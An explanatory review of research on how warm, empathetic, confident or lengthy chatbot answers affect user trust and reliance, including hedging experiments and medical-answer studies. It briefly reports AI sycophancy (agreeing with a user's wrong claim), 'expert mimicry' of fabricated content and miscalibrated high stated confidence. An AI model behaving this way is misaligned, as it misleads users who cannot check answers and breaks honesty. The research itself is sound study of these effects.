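# Persuasive and empathetic style in language models, and user trust that may outrun competence

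## What style, trust, reliance and competence mean here

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and writes replies to what users type. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them much like advisers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, most of whose messages ask for information or practical guidance.

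People who ask for guidance often cannot check the answer, but they can notice how it sounds. Chatbots tend to sound fluent and friendly, and can do so even when they are wrong, so researchers have begun to test whether a warm or confident manner makes people trust and follow a model more than its accuracy warrants. In some experiments, though, people rate an AI's words highly but remain wary of the AI.

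Two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the style of an answer changes what a person believes or does when the content stays the same. The second is whether training a model to adopt a style changes how often it is right. A friendly chatbot could mislead people because its style sways them or because its training made it less accurate, and fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other.

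### Terms

The examples imagine a tenant who asks a chatbot how much notice she must give before moving out.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The wording of an answer (its warmth, expressed confidence, length and conversational manner), as distinct from what it asserts | Putting "Great question!" before "You must give two months' notice" changes the style and leaves the assertion alone. |
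| Competence | How often the system is right or gives advice that serves the user, measured independently of how it sounds | The chatbot gives the correct notice period for 80 of 100 contracts. |
| Perceived competence | How capable users judge the system to be | The tenant guesses that it would get 95 of the 100 right. |
| Warmth | The degree to which wording leads people to infer friendliness and good intent | "Moving is stressful, I hope the new place works out" gives her the feeling that the chatbot is on her side. |
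| Cognitive empathy | Recognising what someone feels | The reply mentions her likely worry about paying two rents at once. |
| Affective empathy | Sharing the feeling | A friend who hears about the two rents becomes anxious too. |
| Motivational empathy | Caring about the person's welfare | The friend wants her to come out of it well and offers to ring the landlord. |
| Trust | An attitude: the belief that one can depend on the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire | She ticks 6 out of 7 beside "I can depend on this chatbot". |
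| Reliance | A behaviour: acting on the system's answer | She gives two months' notice because of the reply. |
| Overreliance | Accepting an answer that is wrong | Her contract requires three months, and she still gives two. |
| Underreliance | Rejecting an answer that is right | Her contract requires two months, but she disbelieves the reply and gives one. |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy | She depends on the chatbot for notice periods, which it gets right, and not for court fees, which it gets wrong. |
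| Sycophancy | A model's tendency to affirm what the user says or does, even when it is wrong | She writes that one month is surely enough, and the chatbot agrees. |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of a finished model on chosen examples to change how it responds | The developer trains the chatbot on thousands of friendly replies. |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message | The developer writes "Be encouraging" at the top of every conversation. |
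| Label effect | The change in how readers judge a text when someone tells them that an AI or a human wrote it | She thinks less of a letter after hearing that a chatbot drafted it. |

Style is easiest to see when researchers keep the content the same. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) showed 407 people a fictional flood-protection budget that experts had recommended, then had them chat with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. Every version of the assistant drew on the same prewritten arguments, but the warm version added some emojis and a greeting that praised the question.

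The terms for empathy come from research on people. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) follow the common division of empathy into cognitive and affective parts and note that language models lack the emotional mechanisms behind human empathy. Experiments with chatbots can therefore measure how much empathy readers perceive in a reply, which differs from whether anyone shares their feelings or cares.

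### Judging people and machines by warmth and competence

The stereotype content model, a well-established account in social psychology, holds that people judge each other mainly on warmth and competence. Susan Fiske and colleagues set it out in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002). Warmth is about whether the other person means well, and competence is about whether they can act on their intentions. In their review *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007), Fiske, Cuddy and Glick report that these two dimensions account for 82% of the variance in how people perceive everyday social behaviour. People judge warmth first, and when they see a face for a tenth of a second, they judge its trustworthiness more consistently than its competence.

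Psychologists who use the stereotype content model treat trustworthiness as part of warmth, because by trustworthiness they mean honest intentions. Trust as defined in the table is broader, since a person can believe that a chatbot means no harm and still not depend on its arithmetic. "Competence" in the stereotype content model always means perceived competence, whether or not the perception is accurate.

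When people judge an individual, their ratings of warmth and competence tend to be modestly positively correlated. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it is one way people could mistake friendliness for ability. When people judge social groups, the correlation is often negative. Americans rate older people as warm but incompetent and rich people as competent but cold. So the theory doesn't predict whether a warmer chatbot will seem more or less competent. That may depend on whether users treat the chatbot as an individual or as one more machine.

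McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, applied the model to AI in nine studies with 3,300 participants. People attributed more intention to virtual assistants, recommender systems and game-playing programs than to ordinary tools with similar uses. When they wrote freely about AI systems, about a tenth of their text concerned warmth and slightly more concerned competence. They saw systems whose goals matched human interests as warmer, and systems that ran without human direction as more competent. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, these ratings predicted people's willingness to cooperate with an AI player. McKee and colleagues did not set out to test whether wording affects perceived warmth or competence. *The silicon service spectrum* reports the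 same two dimensions in people's impressions of chatbots, with the warmest default manner in models of middling competence.

### Why style is evidence in a person and weaker evidence in a model

Style can be reasonable evidence of what a human speaker knows or cares about. Someone who uses the vocabulary of tenancy law correctly and cites the right clause has usually spent time learning it, and few people would do that just to sound good once. Patient listening is similar evidence of care, since an hour of it takes an hour of the listener's time. A cue is informative to the extent that it is more common among people who know or care than among people who don't, and the effort it requires keeps the second group from producing it.

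Fiske and colleagues describe an asymmetry in how people judge kindness and competence. People assume that anyone can be nice when it suits them, so a kind act proves little, while a single unkind act counts heavily. They treat competence as hard to fake, so one skilled performance is strong evidence of ability, and a few later lapses do little damage, as with an absent-minded professor. This inference about competence fails for language models, because they can produce expert-sounding prose just as easily when the content is false.

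*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "expert mimicry" for models presenting fabricated content, as well as facts, with citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing. Users can mistake this polish for reliability. Training may make the problem worse, because the people who rate replies during training often prefer the confident-sounding one, whether or not it is correct. A developer can also specify a style in the system prompt, as Yazan and colleagues did.

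Some direct evidence suggests that listeners learn less from a model's manner than from a person's. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, advisers used text chat to try to talk participants out of their answers to reasoning questions, and the researchers randomly assigned each adviser the true or the false side. On the last question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. Humans did worst, at 26%, when they argued for a falsehood they did not believe. Something in their messages apparently revealed that they were arguing for a falsehood, and GPT-5's messages may have revealed less, though chance could explain the difference between the humans' 32-point gap and GPT-5's 15-point gap in a sample of this size.

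### Trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. But people also rely on systems they do not much trust, to save time or reduce their workload. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students were openly sceptical of AI's competence but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts' competence but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following it.

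Trust and reliance diverged in another way in the flood-budget experiment. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more. Warm wording alone made the assistant slightly less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than it did with the neutral assistant, though their decisions showed no detectable difference. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget turned against it. Yazan and colleagues built the scenario without a correct answer, so these figures measure reliance but not how much of it was overreliance.

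In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students each discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser, which was actually OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and learned the right answer after each conversation. For one group, the adviser argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions. These students still adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it 2.5 out of 7.

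The 61% somewhat overstates the adviser's influence, because the students felt unsure about the fifth question and many would have switched without much persuasion. Jones and colleagues put the average chance of a switch at about 40%. When a later experiment used questions on which people were confident and correct, an adviser with the same bad record persuaded only 21%. The questionnaire did rank the always-right, half-right and always-wrong advisers in the correct order, with scores of 4.1, 3.9 and 2.5. But nobody could have worked out from those scores that students followed the three advisers 95%, 80% and 61% of the time.

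That later experiment is also relevant to calibrated trust. With feedback after each question, people followed a reliably right adviser 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the right adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so reliance no longer tracked accuracy. Most people who ask a chatbot a real question get no immediate feedback on whether the answer was right.

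If researchers measure reliance by how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, they include cases where the person would have given that answer anyway. Many therefore record an answer before the advice and count how often people switch, but a switch can make the answer better or worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and concludes that trust measurements do not show whether people do this. Researchers need to measure both how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

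### When extra trust helps and when it hurts

With those two rates one can work out what a change in style does to the user's results. Let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. After rejecting a wrong answer, the user finds the right one with probability r. Assume that whoever rejects a right answer ends up wrong. The share of right final answers is then

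p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − w)·r

The first term counts the right answers that the user accepts, and the second the wrong ones that the user catches and repairs.

In this example with invented numbers, r is 0.4. When the model writes in a neutral style, the user accepts 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. When it writes warmly, the user accepts 92% and 65%. Warmth makes this user more accepting overall and a little worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

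If the model is right 80% of the time, the neutral style leads to right final answers 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4), and the warm style 76.4% of the time (0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.4). Warmth helps here even though it increases overreliance. If the model is right only 40% of the time, switching from the neutral to the warm style lowers the share of right final answers from 46% to 45.2%. Trust rises by the same amount in both cases, and whether that helps or harms depends on the model's accuracy.

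The warm and neutral styles do equally well when the model's accuracy is about 46%, but this break-even point depends on r. If a user can repair 80% of the wrong answers they reject (r = 0.8), warmth does harm whenever accuracy is below about 63%, because such a user loses more by accepting a wrong answer. These figures assume that warmth leaves the model's accuracy, p, unchanged. If training for warmth also lowers accuracy, as it has in some experiments, the gain can disappear. A warm model would need to be right about 74% of the time to match a neutral model that is right 80% of the time.

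### How competent models are in late 2026

Language models are now accurate on many tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, cite gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. Their own test instead has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 sets of four near-identical variants. Kelly and colleagues kept questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores understate how well models do on easy questions in general.

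On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right on four tries at each of the four variants, sixteen in all, the average for those five fell to 86%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The drop was steeper further down the list, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63%. Some decline is inevitable when one wrong answer in sixteen counts as a failure, but only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. The rest came from questions that a model failed every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so people who only exchange text with a chatbot will see fewer of these failures.

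An average of 97% can therefore include questions on which p is close to zero, and these may look no different from similar questions. In one set of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all the models, that variant produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three variants together produced 11. The wording of the wrong answers gave little warning. Kelly and colleagues had two AI judges review the failures, and the judges found an expression of doubt or an alternative answer in only 13% to 19% of them. Kelly and colleagues did not run the same check on the right answers, so we don't know whether models hedge more when they are wrong.

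## Which features of an answer raise trust

Kadambi and colleagues tested four features of a chatbot's answers that might affect trust: warmth, apparent competence, cognitive empathy and affective empathy. Their 115 participants had more than 2,000 exchanges with Google's Gemini 2.0, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. The researchers instructed Gemini to vary its warmth and competence for 58 participants, and to vary its cognitive and affective empathy for the other 57. Each feature had a minimal, a medium and a maximal level.

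Every participant discussed one topic (biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships) and saw each of the nine combinations of levels twice. After every two exchanges, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on several questions, including how much they trusted it. The table shows how trust changed and includes χ² (chi-squared), a statistic that is larger when the differences between levels are harder to explain by chance.

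| What the instructions varied | χ² for trust | Change in trust from minimal to medium | Change in trust from medium to maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 290 | +1.97 | +0.34 |
| Warmth | 20 | +0.54 | None detectable |
| Cognitive empathy | 28 | +0.53 | None detectable |
| Affective empathy | 1 | None detectable | None detectable |

Apparent competence affected trust the most, by a wide margin. The effects of warmth and cognitive empathy levelled off at the medium level, so making an already friendly chatbot friendlier would probably add little trust. Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that the effect of warmth depended on the level of competence, so friendliness seems to have added a little trust even when the chatbot sounded incapable.

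Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while apparent competence had no detectable effect on how human it seemed. Participants also rated the warmer versions about 0.4 points more competent than the coldest ones, a small halo effect.

The result for cognitive empathy is harder to interpret. Telling Gemini to show as much cognitive empathy as possible raised participants' ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.3 points, but raised their ratings of its competence by 0.8. Participants may have trusted these replies more, mainly because the replies seemed more capable and only slightly because participants felt understood.

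### Sounding capable and being capable

In this experiment, "competence" was a manner the researchers asked Gemini to adopt. Their instructions described it as a perceived ability to achieve goals and linked it to intelligence, efficiency, skill and confidence. The researchers didn't measure whether the replies were accurate, so the χ² of 290 shows that people trust a chatbot that sounds capable, but not whether they trusted it more than it deserved.

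The instructions may also have changed the content. A model told to seem incompetent might give vague or wrong answers, and participants rated the minimal versions 2.6 points less useful than the medium ones. If those answers really were worse, it was sensible to trust them less. The step from medium to maximal is closer to a choice developers face, and it added only a third of a point.

The participants came from a university subject pool and the Los Angeles area, and their average age was under 21. The study measured their trust with a single question that wasn't tied to any decision, so we don't know whether they would have followed the chatbot's advice.

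In the flood-budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, warmth made the assistant less persuasive. An assistant that explained its points through the participant's job or hobbies also persuaded less than the neutral one, but an assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the neutral one. People who trusted the assistant more were easier to persuade, but neither warmth nor tailoring affected persuasion by changing trust. Each participant encountered only one assistant, whereas Kadambi's participants encountered nine versions in a row, and being able to compare them may have made differences in manner more noticeable than they would be in ordinary use.

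### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, checked the accuracy of models' answers and compared model confidence with human confidence. Model confidence is the probability that a model assigns internally to its chosen answer, which users normally don't see. Human confidence is how likely a person thinks the answer is to be right after reading the model's explanation. The 301 participants read explanations by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, or by a version of GPT-4o on trivia questions.

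To measure how far confidence departs from accuracy, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the average confidence in the group and accₘ is the share of its answers that were right. If people give a group of answers a 90% chance of being right on average and 60% are right, that group's error is 30 percentage points. The calibration gap is the difference between the humans' error and the model's own. For all three models, people's confidence matched accuracy less closely than the model's did. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the model.

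Participants' confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, and participants' confidence only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

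The size of the overestimate depends partly on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident on this set. People have much less room to overestimate a model that is right 95% of the time.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in those with long explanations. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They picked out the right answer of a pair 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

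Current models often write at length. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal research, the experts' reference answers averaged 536 words, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Much of the extra text was headings, background and undisputed points of law. Models that wrote more tended to be more accurate (a correlation of about 0.7), but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with only about 990 words. Length might therefore help someone a little in choosing between models, but this doesn't show that a model's longer answers are more reliable than its shorter ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length from the same model didn't help people judge it.

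In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two answers to the same query side by side, and people did not always find the objectively better one more trustworthy.

### Persuasive explanations

An explanation could still be useful if its reasons helped people spot a bad answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this in a preregistered experiment (one whose hypotheses are recorded in advance). They asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case and was right roughly 70% of the time.

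One group saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation in a neutral style, a persuasive style or a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". In that last style, GPT-4o described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Average length was similar across the styles, so it probably doesn't explain differences between them.

The explanations made people follow the predictions more but did not detectably change how often they made the right decision. The increase was clearest with the neutral explanations and tapered off with the propaganda style. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to keep rising as the wording became more persuasive, but participants may have found the most extreme explanations unconvincing.

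When the researchers analyzed right and wrong predictions separately, they found that reliance had increased on both, and by at least as much on the wrong ones. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

People followed a mostly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate, but an experiment of this size could easily miss the small gain we would expect. Each decision had only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction was automatically right. If explanations raise reliance by five percentage points on right and wrong predictions alike, a model that is right 70% of the time adds only two points to people's accuracy (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit or harm than against a small one.

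Participants also learned after every case whether they had decided correctly. Without that feedback, they might have had more trouble noticing that a fluent explanation had misled them.

### Hedging as a remedy

If confident wording can mislead people, a model could say when it is unsure, and people do notice such phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". The figures were 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although many speakers would use these two phrases interchangeably.

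That trivia task used no real model answers, so people had little to judge by except the phrase. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in fuller answers. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most could not answer from memory. Some participants had only the internet, while others also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

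| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced users' agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and improved accuracy, but by amounts that chance could explain. People without the AI were still the most accurate, which is unsurprising given that the AI was right only half the time.

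Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. The hedges still helped, partly, it seems, because they made people wary of the whole system. Participants in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without one, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges.

Random hedges would work poorly in a more accurate system. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better system, random hedges would stop helping once the system was right about 74% of the time. At 95% accuracy, they would lower people's accuracy by about 2.4 points on average (0.95 × 3.0 − 0.05 × 8.4). These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show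 why hedges need to appear mainly on wrong answers.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how hedging affects people's acceptance of an AI's contributions to a joint task. The researchers knew which contributions were wrong and first added hedges to exactly those. People's acceptance of the errors fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct contributions did not detectably change.

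Then the researchers placed hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. Of 42 hedges, 29 were on errors and 13 on correct contributions. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that chance could explain. Acceptance of the hedged correct contributions fell much further, from 87% to 49%. If the same number of people judged each contribution, the hedges prevented about as many right acceptances as wrong ones. People also accepted the unhedged errors slightly more often than before, perhaps because the lack of a hedge reassured them.

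So the remedy depends on how well a model can identify its own mistakes and whether its wording reflects what it knows. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models hedge little and that their stated confidence averages 94%, however good or bad their explanations are. It also cites research showing that models are less likely to give probabilities when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious, even though the user may badly need to know the odds in those cases.

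Some ways of displaying uncertainty have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect its errors. When the display showed the uncertainty of each relation in the answer instead, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

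Hedges might have the opposite effect in ordinary conversations, though the evidence is observational. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify how users responded in 489,283 real exchanges from 2023 to 2025. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to checkable claims or recommendations. Both reactions were generally more common when the answer expressed uncertainty, and the association was slightly stronger for requests for support. Hard questions could explain some of this, since they may lead models to hedge and users to ask for evidence.

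Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, while only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The saved records may lack some links that users saw. They also don't show whether users clicked a link or looked elsewhere, so we can't tell how many people checked an answer without mentioning it.

### One answer at two levels of certainty

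An answer's style is well calibrated if its wording tells the user how likely it is to be right. Take the tenant from the earlier examples. A chatbot with strong grounds for its answer could write:

> You must give two months' notice.

With weaker grounds, it could write:

> I think you must give two months' notice, but contracts differ and I could be wrong. I'd check the termination clause before writing to your landlord.

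Both answers give the same notice period. The first needs no "I'm certain" because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people already read a plain statement as a confident one. The second tells her why the chatbot is unsure and where she can check. A chatbot could also give a number, as in the sample phrase "I am 60% confident that…" from Microsoft's design guidance. A number avoids the confusion between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but it is useful only if about 60% of such answers are right. Microsoft also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, so developers should test them with their own users.

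Calibrated wording helps users choose which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It states 80 answers plainly, of which 95% are right, and hedges the other 20, of which 55% are right. A user who accepts every answer ends up with 87 right. If she instead checks only the hedged answers, keeps the right ones and corrects 80% of the wrong ones, she ends up with about 94. If the chatbot had placed its 20 hedges at random, the same amount of checking would have left her with only about 89.

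Calibrated wording helps users reach correct answers only if they can fix the errors they find. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such wording by selecting cases in which the certainty expressed in an explanation happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at judging which answers were right, and their confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they usually didn't know enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. That is a good reason for a hedged answer to include where users can look for the right one.

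The stated reason for doubt also has to be real. In one example from Steyvers and colleagues, instructions about style changed what GPT-3.5 asserted. The exam question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure of this answer, the model wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When told to sound sure and be brief, it gave the right answer but wrongly claimed that velocity is conserved in collisions.

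Developers may have a commercial reason to avoid hedging even when it helps users. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their willingness to use the search engine from 1 to 5. Those who saw first-person hedges averaged 2.91 and those who saw none averaged 3.25, although the first group answered more questions correctly with the engine's help.

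## Medical answers that lay readers could not grade

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that a chatbot could have a better bedside manner than doctors, at least in writing. They took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers and put each one to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Health professionals compared the doctor's reply with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which.

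The professionals preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 comparisons. On scales from 1 to 5, the chatbot's replies averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, while the doctors' averaged 3.26 and 2.15. In one case, a runner had hit their head on a metal bar, and the doctor listed the warning signs that should send them to an emergency room. The three professionals who judged this case rated the quality of the doctor's information slightly higher (4.67 against 4.33), but all of them preferred the chatbot's reply, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the doctor's 2.33.

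ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52, so evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy. They still preferred the chatbot 62% of the time when the doctor's reply was in the longest quarter of doctors' replies. But that quarter included replies as short as about 62 words, so most of them were probably much shorter than ChatGPT's.

No patient rated these replies or acted on them, so the study does not show whether they helped anyone. The evaluators, who were also co-authors, considered accuracy only as part of overall quality and did not check separately for invented facts. The replies were also compared with short answers that volunteers wrote to strangers, which are easier to outdo than answers from a doctor who knows the patient.

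Later comparisons mostly had similar results. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the test with a large online sample, and these readers also rated the chatbot's replies higher for empathy, quality and trust. The chatbot's replies contained more validation and more medical information, had a clearer structure and seemed less hurried, so we can't attribute the higher ratings to any one of these features. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested newer models and reports that over 90% of ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were favourable on nine of ten criteria. GPT-5 reached that level on seven, but not on empathy or on recognising uncertainty. For doctors' Reddit replies, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable on nine of the criteria.

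*An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals' Q&A capabilities* found that the chatbot scored higher than professionals on empathy and family satisfaction in intensive care, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Doctors did better in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared answers to questions about medicines. Evaluators in that study recognised almost every chatbot answer as AI-written, so removing the author's name may not prevent evaluators from knowing whether a chatbot wrote the answer.

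### Lay readers and inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay readers notice when a medical answer is inaccurate. The researchers collected 150 questions with doctors' answers from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and generated an AI answer to each with GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high-accuracy if no physician said "no" and at most two said "maybe", and as low-accuracy if most of the verdicts were "maybe" or "no". High-accuracy answers made up 56% of the AI answers.

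The researchers selected 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. They recruited 100 people for each of three experiments and showed each person ten questions, each with one answer.

In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

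In the second, people judged the answers without being told the source. They said whether each answer was valid and rated the other statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), imagining themselves as the patient.

| Judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
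| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Readers rated high-accuracy AI answers above doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about the same as doctors' answers, with small leads that could be due to chance. Their willingness to follow the advice did not detectably differ among the three types of answer. Shekar and colleagues warn that inaccurate answers could lead people to seek unnecessary care, but the differences on the question about seeking care could also be due to chance.

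The comparison between the two kinds of AI answer matters most for calibrated trust. People rated the more accurate kind only 0.2 points higher on trust, and they called 87% of the less accurate answers valid. Someone who relied on their own judgment of validity would have filtered out very few of the less accurate answers.

The third experiment added a randomly assigned label at the start that attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The doctor label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers more than either other label did. It had no detectable effect on trust in low-accuracy answers, but with only 100 people split between three labels, the difference between the high- and low-accuracy results may be due to chance.

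### How inaccurate the answers were

An answer could fall into the "low accuracy" group without containing anything plainly false. For example, the group included answers that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes."

The physicians also knew they were grading an AI. When three of them also graded the doctors' answers, they scored the AI's lower on accuracy. Six other physicians graded both without knowing the source and found no detectable difference. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been as good as the doctors', in which case lay readers were reasonable to rate them alike.

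The result is good evidence that lay readers barely distinguished the AI answers physicians endorsed from the ones physicians doubted, but much weaker evidence about how people would react to a dangerous answer.

### What in the text could explain the ratings

Shekar and colleagues did not manipulate style, so we can only look for features that differed between the answers. Length is an unlikely explanation, since all three types averaged 40 to 47 words. The researchers also found no detectable difference in sentiment (how positive or negative the words were) or in a standard readability score.

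But people found the AI's answers easier to understand, perhaps because they were written more cleanly. In the paper's examples, the doctors' answers contain typos, abbreviations and odd breaks, while GPT-3's are in complete, tidy sentences. One doctor's answer begins "2 difficulties with: this question", and another repeats the patient's message before answering it. A readability formula can easily miss this difference.

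One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied in one fluent sentence that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". Many lay readers would find GPT-3's reply easier to follow, and without the doctor's answer to compare, they would have little reason to doubt it.

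My best guess would be clarity, in other words, but the study cannot confirm it.

 Researchers could test it by correcting the doctors' typos and layout, leaving the medical content alone, and asking people to rate the answers again.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to patient-style questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With Gemini, laypeople tended to place more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. Ten lay raters are too few to establish whether the two chatbots really differ.

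### From rating advice to acting on it

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people about how they had looked for health information online. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for this, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media, so people seem to have been more cautious about following a chatbot's advice but also less likely to check it. The survey did not measure whether the advice was right.

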